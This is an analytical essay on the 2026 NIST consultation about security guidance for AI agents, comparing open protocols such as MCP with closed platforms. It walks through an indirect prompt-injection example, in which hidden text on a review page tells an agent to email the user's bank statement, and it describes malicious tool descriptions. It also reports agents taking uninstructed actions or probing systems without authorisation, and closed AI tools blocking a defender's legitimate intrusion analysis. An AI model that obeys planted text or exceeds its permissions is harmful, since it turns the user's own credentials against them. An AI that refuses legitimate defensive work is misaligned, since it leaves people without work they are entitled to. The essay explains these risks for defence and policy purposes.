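# Open standards or closed platforms: the debate over government security guidance for AI agents

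## The decision governments face and the terms of the debate

Government security guidance for AI agents is advice that public bodies publish on how to build, deploy and supervise software that acts on a person's behalf. In the United States the work falls mainly to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes standards and guidance but does not regulate. In January 2026 NIST began asking companies, researchers and the public what such guidance should contain. Some respondents want agents from different makers to connect to tools, and to each other, through open standards that many communities maintain. Others put more trust in platforms that one company controls from end to end, and many want government to recommend neither.

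For example, NIST could advise organisations to connect their agents to tools through a named public protocol, so that staff can inspect the connection and change suppliers later. It could instead advise them to use only tools that a platform's owner has reviewed. Or it could ask them to keep every tool within the permissions users have granted, and let their engineers decide how. This advice would be voluntary, but companies build to government guidance and buyers copy it into contracts, so the wording can influence a market that has not yet settled on its interfaces.

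### What an agent is and why its security differs

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions on someone's behalf and carries them out through tools, accounts and other software. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which opened the consultation, describes an agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools. The model produces text, and the scaffolding turns some of that text into an action, such as a search, a payment or a change to a file. It then passes the result back to the model, which picks the next step.

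*NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (Loring and Lee, 2026), a law-firm commentary, contrasts an assistant that drafts an email, which a person must still review and send, with an agent that accepts invitations and moves meetings while its user is offline. GAO, Congress's audit agency, makes a similar distinction in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), which describes agents as systems that create content and also operate autonomously, making decisions as conditions change. NIST limited its own inquiry to systems that can cause persistent changes outside themselves and excluded ordinary chatbots.

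To make such changes, an agent needs delegated authority, meaning permissions from a person or organisation, such as a login for a mailbox, a stored payment card or the right to alter a database. A chatbot's bad output can do little until its user acts on it, but an agent that goes wrong has already acted under its owner's credentials. Ordinary access control catches few of these errors, because a mail service, for example, checks the agent's login and finds it valid.

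Legal definitions have the same gap. US law on federal information security defines an incident partly as an event that endangers information "without lawful authority". *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the Technology Policy Institute's analysis of the filings, reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing federal definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

One remedy is to give agents less access. In a joint document summarised by TechTarget's *News brief*, security agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand recommended that organisations avoid giving agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. That limits the damage an agent can do, but also the work it can do.

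Attackers can use indirect prompt injection to turn an agent's delegated authority against its user. They hide instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or a tool's reply. Suppose a woman asks her agent to compare local plumbers and email the best one to book a visit. One review page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI system to find the latest bank statement in the mailbox and send it to a certain address. The woman doesn't see the instruction, but the agent reads it because its software fetches the page as plain text.

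The agent's language model receives her request and the page's content as one stream of text. Developers train models to give the user's words priority, but nothing in the stream forces the model to treat the page only as information. If the model treats the hidden line as an instruction, the scaffolding searches the mailbox and sends the message, both of which she had given it permission to do. A chatbot with no tools could do little more with the same page than give her a slanted summary.

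NIST's notice sorts the new risks into three groups. The first is hostile data, either in training or, as with the plumber's page, in use. The second is models with deliberately planted backdoors. The third is models that nobody has tampered with but that still threaten security, for instance by meeting a goal as written in a way its author did not want. The choice between open and closed designs bears most directly on hostile data in use, since it affects who may put text in front of an agent. It matters less for backdoored or misaligned models, which can misbehave over any protocol and on any platform. For those models, the design of the connections mainly affects how much harm they can do.

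### How agents reach their tools

The most prominent shared design for these connections is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting AI systems to tools and data. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, created it in 2024, and a foundation now holds it. A common protocol reduces the number of connections developers have to build. Connecting *m* agents to *n* tools without one takes up to *m* × *n* separate connectors, whereas a shared protocol needs only *m* + *n* implementations, one for each agent and each tool. For ten agents and a hundred tools, that is 110 implementations instead of up to 1,000 connectors.

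The owner of a tool runs an MCP server, a program that offers the tool to agents. When an agent's application connects, the server sends a list of what it offers, with each item's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts. The application passes the list to the model. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, the application sends the call, and the server returns a result for the model to read.

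Text written by strangers therefore reaches the model at two points, in a tool's description and in its result. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains widely used login standards, warned NIST in its filing that a malicious server can supply descriptions that lead an agent to leak secrets or run harmful code. Any system that lets a model choose tools by reading their descriptions has this weakness, even if its owner keeps the interface private. MCP's openness therefore doesn't cause the weakness, but it does affect how many strangers can write the descriptions.

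### Four meanings of "open"

People who argue for or against open agents can mean different things by "open". One meaning is that anyone can read the standard, which lets outside researchers look for flaws in the design. Another is that anyone can implement it without paying a fee, and whether a customer can find a second supplier depends on this. A third is that outsiders can join the process of developing the standard, which gives them some say over what the next version fixes. A fourth is that anyone can take part in the resulting network, with no owner to refuse them. This lets in attackers as well as honest newcomers, so much of the security worry about openness is about who can participate and has little to do with publishing the standard.

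An open standard is a published specification that anyone may implement and that is maintained through a process outsiders can join. Access to a network that uses an open standard can still be restricted. For example, a bank can run an MCP server that only its own staff may reach, and MCP is still an open protocol. A closed platform is a family of products whose owner sets the interfaces, decides who may connect and can disconnect them. A decentralised community is a group of developers who maintain shared specifications or networks without a single owner who can admit or exclude participants.

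Four familiar kinds of system show that the properties can occur separately. The registry in the table is the Ethereum Name Service, which records names on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. ISO is the International Organization for Standardization. The documents that respondents cited to NIST included its standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001.

| System | Can anyone read the text? | May anyone implement it without a fee? | Can outsiders join the process? | May anyone take part in the network? |
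|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Yes | Yes | Partly: anyone may propose a change, and maintainers decide | Yes, though each application chooses which servers it accepts |
| Phone app store | Mostly: the owner publishes its rules and developer documents | No | No | Only after the owner's review |
| Ethereum Name Service | Yes | Yes | Partly: anyone may comment, and holders of its tokens vote | Yes, for a fee |
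| ISO standard sold for a fee | Only buyers | Usually, though patent holders may charge royalties | Partly: through national standards bodies | There is often no network to join |

Real products mix these properties. A company can keep its model and code secret, build its agent to use MCP, and still allow only a short list of MCP servers it has reviewed. Such a product is a closed platform on top of an open standard. Much of the practical argument is about this combination, particularly who should control the list. Interoperability, the ability of agents and tools from different makers to work together, is also a matter of degree, because the shared protocol makes a connection possible, but the application's owner can still refuse it.

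"Open source" and "open weights" describe whether outsiders can obtain a program's code or a model's trained parameters. This is separate from whether the interface is public, so an open-source agent can rely on a private interface, and a model can connect through a public one even if its developer never releases its parameters.

### What a NIST framework does, and what US law already prefers

A NIST framework is a structured set of outcomes and practices that an organisation can adopt in whole or in part. The framework for AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (Tabassi, 2023), arranges the work under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). Organisations are expected to apply it "in varying degrees and capacities" and face no fine for ignoring it.

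NIST has influence because federal agencies must follow some of its security publications for their own systems, and their suppliers follow them too. Banks, insurers and company lawyers also borrow NIST's vocabulary when they need to show that they took reasonable care. The filings on agents reflect this habit. The Technology Policy Institute lists NIST's AI framework, its catalogue of security controls and its publication on "zero trust" (designing networks so that no user or device gets access merely by being inside) among the documents respondents cited.

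Loring and Lee expect the agent guidance likewise to become "de facto standards even if not legally binding". That seems fair, given how earlier NIST documents have worked. But they go too far in saying that the new work already turns agent risk into a regulatory compliance obligation. NIST promised only voluntary guidelines and best practices in its January release, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*.

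Federal law already limits NIST's choice of standards. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies, unless doing so would break the law or be impractical. An agency that writes its own specification instead has to explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the agencies. The act also requires NIST to coordinate standards work between government and the private sector.

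OMB fills in the details in Circular A-119, which it last revised in 2016. The circular defines a voluntary consensus standards body by five attributes:

- **Openness:** interested parties can take part on non-discriminatory terms, under transparent procedures.
- **Balance:** a broad range of parties has meaningful involvement, and no single interest dominates.
- **Due process:** participants get public rules, adequate notice, time to review drafts and a fair way to resolve conflicting views.
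- **Appeals:** anyone with a procedural complaint can have it heard impartially.
- **Consensus:** the body reaches general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after considering objections.

"Openness" in this list describes only the process. A qualifying body may sell its standards, as ISO does, and the circular accepts standards for which patent holders charge a reasonable royalty. When a regulator writes a standard into a binding rule, OMB asks it to consider whether the people affected can reasonably obtain the text, which is a weaker requirement than free publication. Federal policy therefore does not commit the government to openness in all four senses.

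The policy still favors consensus standards. An interface that one company sets for its own platform cannot meet the criteria of balance and consensus, so agencies should start from a suitable consensus standard, where one exists, when they write requirements. They can still buy commercial products with proprietary parts and use private standards from groups that fall short of OMB's definition. Timing is the harder problem for AI agents, because protocols like MCP spread among developers within months, while formal bodies usually take years to reach consensus. NIST may therefore have to write guidance before there is any standard to which the legal preference clearly applies.

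### The US consultation of 2026

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the request for information in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 8 January 2026. CAISI tests AI models and works with their developers, and it had already run experiments on agent hijacking. FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* explains that hijacking occurs when an agent takes in data containing malicious instructions.

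CAISI's questions fell into five groups. The first covered threats specific to agents, including those that arise only when several agents interact. The second covered practices that reduce those threats, whether in the model, in the surrounding software or through human approval. The third covered assessment: how to find weaknesses during development, how to detect incidents afterwards, and what information a model's developer should give the companies that build on it. The fourth covered the environments where agents act, and how to restrict agents' access, monitor them and undo their actions. The last covered broader issues, including where government collaboration is most urgent and how other countries approach the problem.

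CAISI's January notice was a technical questionnaire about attacks and defences. It did not ask whether guidance should favour open protocols or closed platforms, and it did not mention MCP. One question covered whether documentation differs between open-source and closed-source models, but that is a narrower matter than who controls the connections. CAISI marked nine questions as priorities for respondents with little time. All nine came from the first four groups, so those respondents could skip the part on government's role.

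The scope widened in February. A NIST concept paper on agent identity, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asked what support respondents were seeing for MCP. Then on 17 February CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. In the launch notice, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the agency argued that without reliable agents and interoperability "innovators may face a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption". It set out three pillars:

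1. Help industry lead the development of agent standards, and strengthen US leadership in international standards bodies.
2. Foster open-source protocols for agents that communities develop and maintain.
3. Advance research on agent security and identity.

A companion page, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), describes the work under each pillar. For the first, NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines to inform industry's work. For the second, it tries to find and reduce barriers to interoperable protocols, while the National Science Foundation funds open-source ecosystems, including agent protocols. The research pillar covers ways to authenticate agents, and security evaluations meant to inform both protocol designers and consumers comparing products.

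With these pillars, the government declared interoperability a goal and attached federal money to open-source protocols before the comment period closed, so it was no longer neutral. Some supporters of open standards might still wish it had gone further. The launch notice did not advise anyone against using a closed platform. "Industry-led" and "community-led" also describe different arrangements, since a few large companies can lead an industry standard and a community protocol can depend on one company's engineers. NIST invited people to shape the initiative through their answers to the January request, which linked a consultation about security to an argument about market structure.

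The comment period closed on 9 March. Cybersecurity Dive counted more than 930 comments from organisations and individuals, and reported that major business groups wanted NIST to prioritise interoperable, risk-based standards. The total measures interest but cannot serve as a poll, because a trade association with hundreds of members counts the same as one person.

In May, NIST published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) as report AI 800-5. The report found wide agreement among commenters that agents present novel threats and that worry about security holds back adoption. Commenters also widely agreed that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. The abstract lists implementation guidance, help with sharing information and the promotion of standards as roles for government.

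The agreement NIST recorded is much firmer about the problem than about the remedy. Nearly every party to the dispute could endorse "promoting standards" because each can interpret it differently. A supporter of MCP can read it as a call to back open protocols, a platform company as a call for common security tests that its own product would pass, and a bank as a call for performance targets that name no technology.

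### New names and later documents

CAISI, which began as the AI Safety Institute, has since changed its name again. In September 2026 an executive order directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to ExecutiveGov, the order covers official communications and documents that do not have the force of statute. In these documents "super intelligence" means AI in general, whereas elsewhere it means a system that far exceeds human ability.

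*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, is the centre's first joint guidance on agents under its new name. It gives developers ten voluntary practices for cases in which highly capable agents take significant uninstructed actions during training or evaluation. On 27 October, NIST staff published ten principles for identifying agents and controlling their access in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a post by Booth and three co-authors (2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that demonstrations and a detailed practice guide will follow.

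NIST also plans to revise its general guidance on responding to security incidents and to write guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. These documents will have to be more specific than the earlier principles. A practice guide has to show working systems, so its writers must choose a protocol, a source of tools and a party that can refuse connections.

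## The case for open standards and decentralised communities

Consensys, which makes the MetaMask cryptocurrency wallet, sent NIST one of the broadest arguments for openness on 9 March 2026. In a post summarising its letter, Consensys describes agents as software with delegated authority and names abuse of that authority as the key risk. It focuses mainly on agents on open financial networks, where they can sign transactions and move funds. Such an agent can lose its owner's money without any break-in, for example by acting on a false price that someone has planted.

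How much money an agent can lose depends on how the owner gave it access to the wallet. An agent that holds the wallet's private key, the secret number that controls the account, can do anything the owner can. Consensys asked NIST to treat this kind of access differently from a limited delegation that the owner can revoke. For example, an owner who wants an agent to rebalance his savings could let it trade between two named currencies, up to $200 a week, and bar it from sending money to anyone else. If an attacker tricks the agent into trying to empty the account, the wallet's software rejects the transfer, although the agent can still make bad trades with the $200.

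Consensys told NIST that open building blocks for such controls already exist. Its examples included MetaMask's delegation tools and the agent registries that De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis proposed in *ERC-8004* (2025), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain. It also warned against setting federal standards without input from the communities that build such tools.

### From delegated authority to monoculture

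The warning takes up only a few sentences of the post. Written out as premises, including one that Consensys leaves unstated, the argument runs as follows:

1. Agents are software with delegated authority, and abuse of that authority is the key risk. (The first half is a definition. The second is an empirical claim about which failures do the most harm.)
2. Infrastructure built for the purpose, such as revocable permissions and checks on each transaction, controls this risk better than later patches do. (Empirical.)
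3. If federal agencies write standards without open-source and decentralised communities, only large, vertically integrated platforms will be able to comply. (Empirical, a prediction.)
4. Companies will have to comply in practice, even if the guidance is formally voluntary. (Empirical, and unstated.)
5. The result will be a monoculture, in which many users depend on the same safety software and one flaw reaches them all. (Empirical, a prediction.)
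6. A monoculture is less resilient than a variety of interoperable implementations. (Empirical.)
7. Government should prefer the more resilient outcome. (A value judgement.)

Consensys concludes that NIST should make open, interoperable standards the foundation of any framework for agent security.

Companies with no stake in blockchains accept much of the first two premises. The Technology Policy Institute reports that Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, all told NIST that agents need at least one fixed, rule-based check outside the model. But the owner of a closed platform could also agree, so these premises alone don't favour openness.

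The third premise is more doubtful, though it would hold if NIST advised, for instance, that a single accountable operator should review every tool and be able to shut down any agent remotely. A platform's owner could do this, but the maintainers of a shared protocol lack that power and mostly don't want it. ACT, a trade association for app developers, similarly warned NIST that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could lock out small developers.

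However, the Technology Policy Institute found little sign of capture so far, because the filings came from companies at many layers of the market and no layer was concentrated enough for one firm to define the framework. NIST had also invited comments from anyone, and by February it was promising to foster community-led protocols. When Consensys wrote, the exclusion it feared had not happened.

The unstated premise is better supported, since companies already use NIST's voluntary documents to show that they took reasonable care. Consensys doesn't offer enough support for the fifth premise. Three large platforms with separately written defences would leave customers with few choices, but they would not share every flaw.

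Even if all seven premises hold, they mainly support giving these communities a part in the work. NIST could avoid the monoculture by taking their advice and writing guidance that names no design. To justify making open standards the foundation, Consensys would have to show that open standards preserve variety better than neutral guidance would. Anthropic's argument about competition comes closer to showing this.

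### Protocols held by a foundation

In its letter to NIST, Anthropic (2026) argued that open protocols make AI companies compete on the quality of their models and the safety of their products, whereas with private protocols they could compete on which integrations they controlled. It called open standards "a competition policy tool" that prevents lock-in and lets companies build a tool once and deploy it everywhere.

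If a hotel-booking service has to build a separate connector for each agent, it will probably start with the agent that has the most users, and it may stop there. Travellers then have a reason to choose that agent even if a smaller rival is safer, and their choice gives the next booking service more reason to build only for the leader. Under a shared protocol, the rival can use the same connector as the leader.

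This removes one advantage of size but leaves others. A customer may stay with an agent because it has years of stored preferences or came with the phone. Competition on safety also requires buyers who can tell a safer agent from a riskier one. Anthropic told NIST in the same letter that there is no agreed way to measure how far agent security is improving, and asked government to help develop the measurements. Until buyers have them, open protocols could well increase competition on price and features while doing little for security.

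Anthropic also asked NIST to recognise that bodies such as the Agentic AI Foundation, the part of the Linux Foundation that holds MCP, can produce credible standards without the long timelines of traditional standards organisations. Its main evidence was how quickly MCP had spread. This shows that developers found the protocol useful, but it is weak evidence that they found its security adequate. Anthropic conceded in its letter that security norms for the open tool ecosystem were underdeveloped, and it relied on reviewed directories of tools as the main remedy.

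Anthropic opposed prescriptive technical mandates in general, arguing that agent designs are changing too fast, and it did not ask NIST to require MCP. It suggested instead that CAISI staff take observer or advisory seats in the bodies where industry writes the standards. One reason it gave was that foundations of this kind help keep the major agent standards under American stewardship, whereas influence in international bodies is harder to coordinate. That reason would do little to persuade someone who advocates networks without owners.

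### Identity standards, and how open they should be

Identity specialists make a narrower case. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) recommends building on existing open standards such as OAuth, which lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. The foundation's volunteers reported that many organisations do the opposite. Members had seen AI assistants at private equity firms log in to email and document systems with a partner's credentials, so the records cannot show which of the two took an action. They had also seen access tokens that lasted four months, although the group recommends tokens that last minutes.

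A closed platform could correct both faults within its own products. The case for a shared standard is stronger when agents cross company boundaries. If a customer's agent deals with a retailer's agent, which then instructs a delivery firm's agent, each company needs a way to check credentials that another issued. The OpenID Foundation told NIST that companies have weak incentives to arrange this because competitive pressure favours "walled-garden strategies" over coordination.

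Andrew Shikiar applies similar reasoning to payments in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). He runs the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the passkeys that are replacing passwords. A merchant has to know that a real person approved an agent's purchase, and up to what amount. Shikiar argues that no single company can or should vouch for this in every transaction. His examples of progress include Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, each of which began inside one large company. In his view, a standard can start at a single firm as long as the whole industry can adopt it and no one vendor owns it.

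Advocates of decentralised identifiers want fewer gatekeepers. These identifiers are names that their holders create and control with cryptographic keys instead of obtaining them from a central registry. The pseudonymous astral100 (2026) asked NIST to add them to its project on agent identity, while accepting that the enterprise standards already in the project met real needs. Members of the Ethereum Name Service community also discussed a submission. According to a post on their forum, *[RFC] Positioning ENS as a Foundational Layer for AI Agent Identity*, they reached no consensus on formalising a standard profile for agents, but the general sentiment favoured sending NIST coordinated comments. A company with a policy department can settle its position faster, so an open invitation to comment may bring in fewer decentralised communities than it seems to. This gives some support to Consensys's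 third premise.

These supporters would give NIST conflicting advice about dealing with unknown agents. Suppose an unknown developer's agent tries to buy a camera from an online shop. ERC-8004 aims to let them trade without prior trust by giving the shop public records of the agent's reputation. In its filing, the OpenID Foundation proposes that only vetted issuers provide credentials, and that systems refuse a connection when they cannot verify the chain of trust behind it. Its models include Microsoft's code-signing system and the certificates in cable modems, both hierarchies with an authority at the top. MCP could carry the request under either approach, because it leaves the decision to whoever runs the application. All three use published standards, so a NIST guide that only recommended "open standards" would not settle whether the shop should accept the order.

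### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The largest organised group on this side formed after the consultation closed. Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, announced the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 with 37 partners, including Cisco, Microsoft, IBM, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The alliance had more than 120 members by 4 August, and Amazon was among the newest. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in September that the alliance had joined it.

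The open source AI alliance campaigns for open models as well as open scaffolding and security tools. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are not members, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Anthropic supports open protocols but keeps the weights of its own models private. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said that the Linux Foundation was vetting hundreds of applicants for membership and that there were some organisations "you may not want to be part of this".

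The alliance mainly argues that defenders need AI tools they can inspect, adapt and run on their own machines. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, the founding statement, cites an intrusion at Hugging Face that summer as an example. Hugging Face's staff first tried to work out what the intruder had done using closed AI tools, but the tools blocked the analysis because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The company then ran GLM 5.2, a model with published weights, on its own infrastructure, examined more than 17,000 actions and contained the intrusion.

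This episode is good evidence that a defender can need a model whose supplier cannot refuse the work. It is weaker evidence for the value of being able to inspect a model, since Hugging Face needed to run the model but not to read its weights. A closed supplier might have met the same need by giving verified security teams a less restricted version in advance. The episode also has little bearing on whether agents should reach their tools through an open protocol.

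Inspection matters more for the scaffolding, which is ordinary code that an engineer can read. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* argues that security depends on the whole system around the model, including identity, permissions, enforcement and recovery, and that each part should be open to testing and audit. If an agent deletes a customer's files, for example, an engineer with access to the code can check whether the scaffolding applied the rule against deletion.

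Neither the founding statement nor the Linux Foundation calls for eliminating closed products. Nvidia's statement accepts that defenders need both closed and open models. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, that modified copies are hard to trace, and that openness alone does not guarantee trust. It asks policymakers to treat open models and tools as defensive assets and avoid sweeping restrictions, which is much less than Consensys wanted from NIST.

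The alliance's most concrete proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), draft guidelines for reporting incidents involving agents. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat wrote the first version. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) says members would agree to report any case where an AI system gets into someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. They would also report certain near misses and preserve the evidence, including the agent's prompts, tool calls and credentials.

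A member would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days. An operator who believed the agent was only in a simulation would still have to report what it did. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers".

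The drafters modelled SAFE on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. That system offers pilots who report an unintentional violation some protection from penalties, but SAFE has no formal safe harbour for companies that disclose damaging details. Nvidia's deputy security chief told Axios there had been very little pushback, but companies have yet to show that they will report when a lawsuit might follow.

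The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says that SAFE's processes should apply equally to open and proprietary systems, and that no single vendor should control the findings. A company that runs a closed platform could therefore join and file reports while keeping all its interfaces private. The proposal makes a case for sharing evidence about failures that people on any side of the dispute could accept.

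### What the supporters stand to gain

All of these supporters have an interest in what NIST recommends.

| Supporter | What it wants to be open | Its interest |
|---|---|---|
| Consensys | Financial networks, wallets and agent registries | It recommended its own MetaMask tools. Marco De Rossi, the MetaMask AI lead who guided its letter, is also an author of ERC-8004. |
| Anthropic | Protocols for connecting agents to tools | It created MCP, and every tool that others build for MCP can also serve its Claude models. |
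| OpenID Foundation | Standards for login and credentials | It is a non-profit, but it offered its own OpenID Federation as a way to meet the need it described, and security vendors are among its participants. |
| FIDO Alliance | Proof that a person authorised a purchase | Agent payments would extend the use of its passkey standards. |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Models, scaffolding and security tools | Nvidia sells chips that run open models, and Cisco and CrowdStrike sell security products. |

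Nvidia's interest is the easiest to trace. OpenShell, its open-source software for confining agents, is free to read and adapt. IT-Online's *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (2026) describes a full design around OpenShell that the company presented in October. The design runs agents on Nvidia's processors and uses its BlueField chips to monitor and stop them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that agents could "think on Rubin, act on Vera and be governed on BlueField", all of which are Nvidia hardware. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that Nvidia also expects to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The alliance's main example comes from Hugging Face's experience. Weatherford said openly that Nvidia wanted to "get ahead of the conversation" about new laws on open and closed models.

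A sceptic can fairly object that these organisations are appealing to the public interest to get government to adopt their own designs. The Technology Policy Institute noted that several respondents in the filings on agent identity promoted their own approaches as the foundation. It warned that whichever architecture NIST chose would become the default that every other firm had to build against, giving its developer a lasting advantage.

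The objection is a good reason to distrust these organisations when they recommend particular products or report facts that outsiders cannot check. Consensys, for example, told NIST that the building blocks already exist, but ERC-8004 was still a draft and one of its authors guided the letter. The OpenID Foundation's examples of shared passwords and four-month tokens come from unnamed companies, so NIST would need to confirm how common they are.

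But the objection doesn't show that any premise is false. Whether a monoculture is fragile, or a shared protocol helps small rivals, doesn't depend on who says so. Owners of closed platforms also have money at stake, so discounting every interested party would leave few arguments on either side.

An open standard also limits what its author can gain, because competitors may implement it too. The author keeps a head start and experienced engineers, but cannot charge for access or shut out rivals. An author who hands the design to a foundation also gives up sole control over later versions. Anthropic did this with MCP. ITPro's *The Jensen Huang controversy overshadowed a major open source announcement at Nvidia* reports that Nvidia did the same with OpenShell in November, giving the software to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. The donation covers the software, but customers who want the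 chip-based monitoring in Nvidia's full design still have to buy the chips.

NIST can allow for these interests by asking whether each recommendation would still make sense if a competitor owned the product. Consensys distinguishes between an agent that holds a private key and one with a limited, revocable delegation. This distinction passes the test easily because any wallet maker could apply it. The OpenID Foundation's advice that access tokens should expire within minutes also passes easily. NIST would need to make a separate comparison between the building blocks Consensys lists and the alternatives before it could recommend any of them.

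## The case for closed platforms

It is unclear whether any respondent asked NIST to base its guidance on closed platforms. Anthropic, Consensys and the OpenID Foundation did not. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), filed by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, treats "incompatible proprietary systems" as an outcome to avoid. Companies that favour closed platforms have mostly argued for them elsewhere or shown their preference in how they design their products.

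Apple has made the fullest case for closed platforms in its disputes with European regulators. Amazon has defended part of that case in an American court, where it is trying to keep another company's shopping agent out of its store. In these disputes, both companies want to keep control over what connects to their own systems, but neither is trying to make everyone build closed platforms. Apple argues that platform owners should be free to take different approaches to interoperability, and Amazon has joined the Open Secure AI Alliance.

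Apple's disputes concern the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that places extra duties on the largest platforms. The act requires the owner of a major operating system to give other companies' products free access to the same features its own products use. In April 2026 the European Commission published draft measures that applied this duty to AI assistants on Google's Android. Apple (2026) filed a 38-page objection in May. The measures did not bind Apple, but Apple warned the Commission against extending the same reading of the law to iPhones.

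### The argument from end-to-end control

Phones keep each app in a separate compartment, so a flaw in a game doesn't expose the banking app. An agent is useful because it crosses those compartments. It can read a flight time in an email, check the calendar and book a taxi. But an attacker who takes over the agent with text hidden in the email can reach the same apps. An agent also chooses its steps as it goes, rather than running code fixed in advance like an ordinary app, so nobody can list beforehand everything it might try.

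A company that controls the model, the tools, the permissions and the software that carries out actions can design them to work together. For example, it can record that a payment request came from an email and not from the user, and have the permission system refuse it. If four different companies make these parts, that record may be lost, and the payment service receives a request that looks valid. Apple argues that the operating system is the only layer that can enforce such limits on every app.

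Apple's new assistant, Siri AI, is an example of a closed platform. Developers can connect their apps to it, but each app has to declare the actions it offers, and Siri AI gets no automatic access to the rest of the app's content, according to Clubic's *Siri AI va pouvoir agir dans toutes vos applications*. Apple sets the format for these declarations and makes the assistant that uses them. A German report, *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet*, points out that this lets other companies' apps work with Siri AI without opening the iPhone to competing assistants.

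Apple's own compromise suggests that a platform owner doesn't need to control every part of an AI agent. Apple told the Commission that rival assistants could send their requests to a "trusted OS agent" inside the operating system. The OS agent would limit the data that reached the rival, check each proposed action and ask the user to confirm where appropriate. If the design works, the owner has to control permissions and execution, but someone else can supply the model. The requests could also travel over a published protocol.

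Companies can also repair closed platforms faster. A prompt injection is only text, so an attacker who finds wording that works can send it to millions of people the same day. The same wording may work on every agent that shares a model and defences. A company that runs its agent on its own servers can add a filter or withdraw a tool for all its users without waiting for them to install anything. If the flaw is in a shared protocol, the maintainers may have to agree on a new version, and then every application and server owner has to adopt it.

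A closed platform can fix flaws in shared parts faster than companies that rely on a common standard, though Apple gives this point little emphasis in its objection. The advantage doesn't extend to the parts each company controls. A company whose agent connects through MCP can still repair its own model, filters and permissions as fast as a closed platform can. A central owner can also send a faulty update to everyone at once.

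Closed platforms also let their owners vet and expel developers. This matters more for agents because a malicious tool's description can influence how the agent uses its other tools. The usual alternative is to ask users which tools they trust. Apple cites a study by Wu and colleagues that tested this with 205 people. None set appropriate permissions for every type of data, and 90% granted too much. When an agent wrongly described data as necessary, 78.2% agreed to share it.

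The study is good evidence against relying on consent alone, but it does not show that the platform's owner should do the vetting. The Commission's draft allowed neutral third parties to vet apps if they applied the same rules to Google's own apps. Apple called this unworkable and compared it to removing the referee from the pitch. It argued that if a harmful app passed the review, nobody would know whether to blame the reviewer, the developer or the platform. But Apple and Google also offer their own assistants, so they would be vetting their competitors.

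Vetting developers also doesn't stop hostile content from people who aren't developers. No one on the platform owns the plumber's review page in the earlier example, and an agent that could read only approved pages would be much less useful. Platform owners can limit what the agent does after reading such a page, which again depends on permissions.

A platform's owner may also be able to detect an attack that no single service could recognise. In that example, the mail service receives only a valid login and an ordinary message, but a company that can see the page, the model's decision and the email can connect them. If the same hidden line then turns up in other users' sessions, the company can block the page for everyone. Apple objected that the Android draft would let assistants imitate a user's taps inside other apps, and that the operating system would then be unable to tell malicious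 commands from the user's own.

Apple can't easily make full use of this advantage, because it sells the iPhone partly on how little of users' data Apple can see. Apple explained in *It’s getting personal* (2024) that it processes data on the device where possible and has chosen not to access much of what users keep there. The phone can check for suspicious sequences locally, but Apple cannot freely compare one person's sessions with another's. A company that runs everything on its own servers can compare them, but its users have less privacy. Separate companies could also pool some of what they see. The Foundation for American Innovation asked NIST to standardise reports of incidents and near misses, including attacks that a system blocked.

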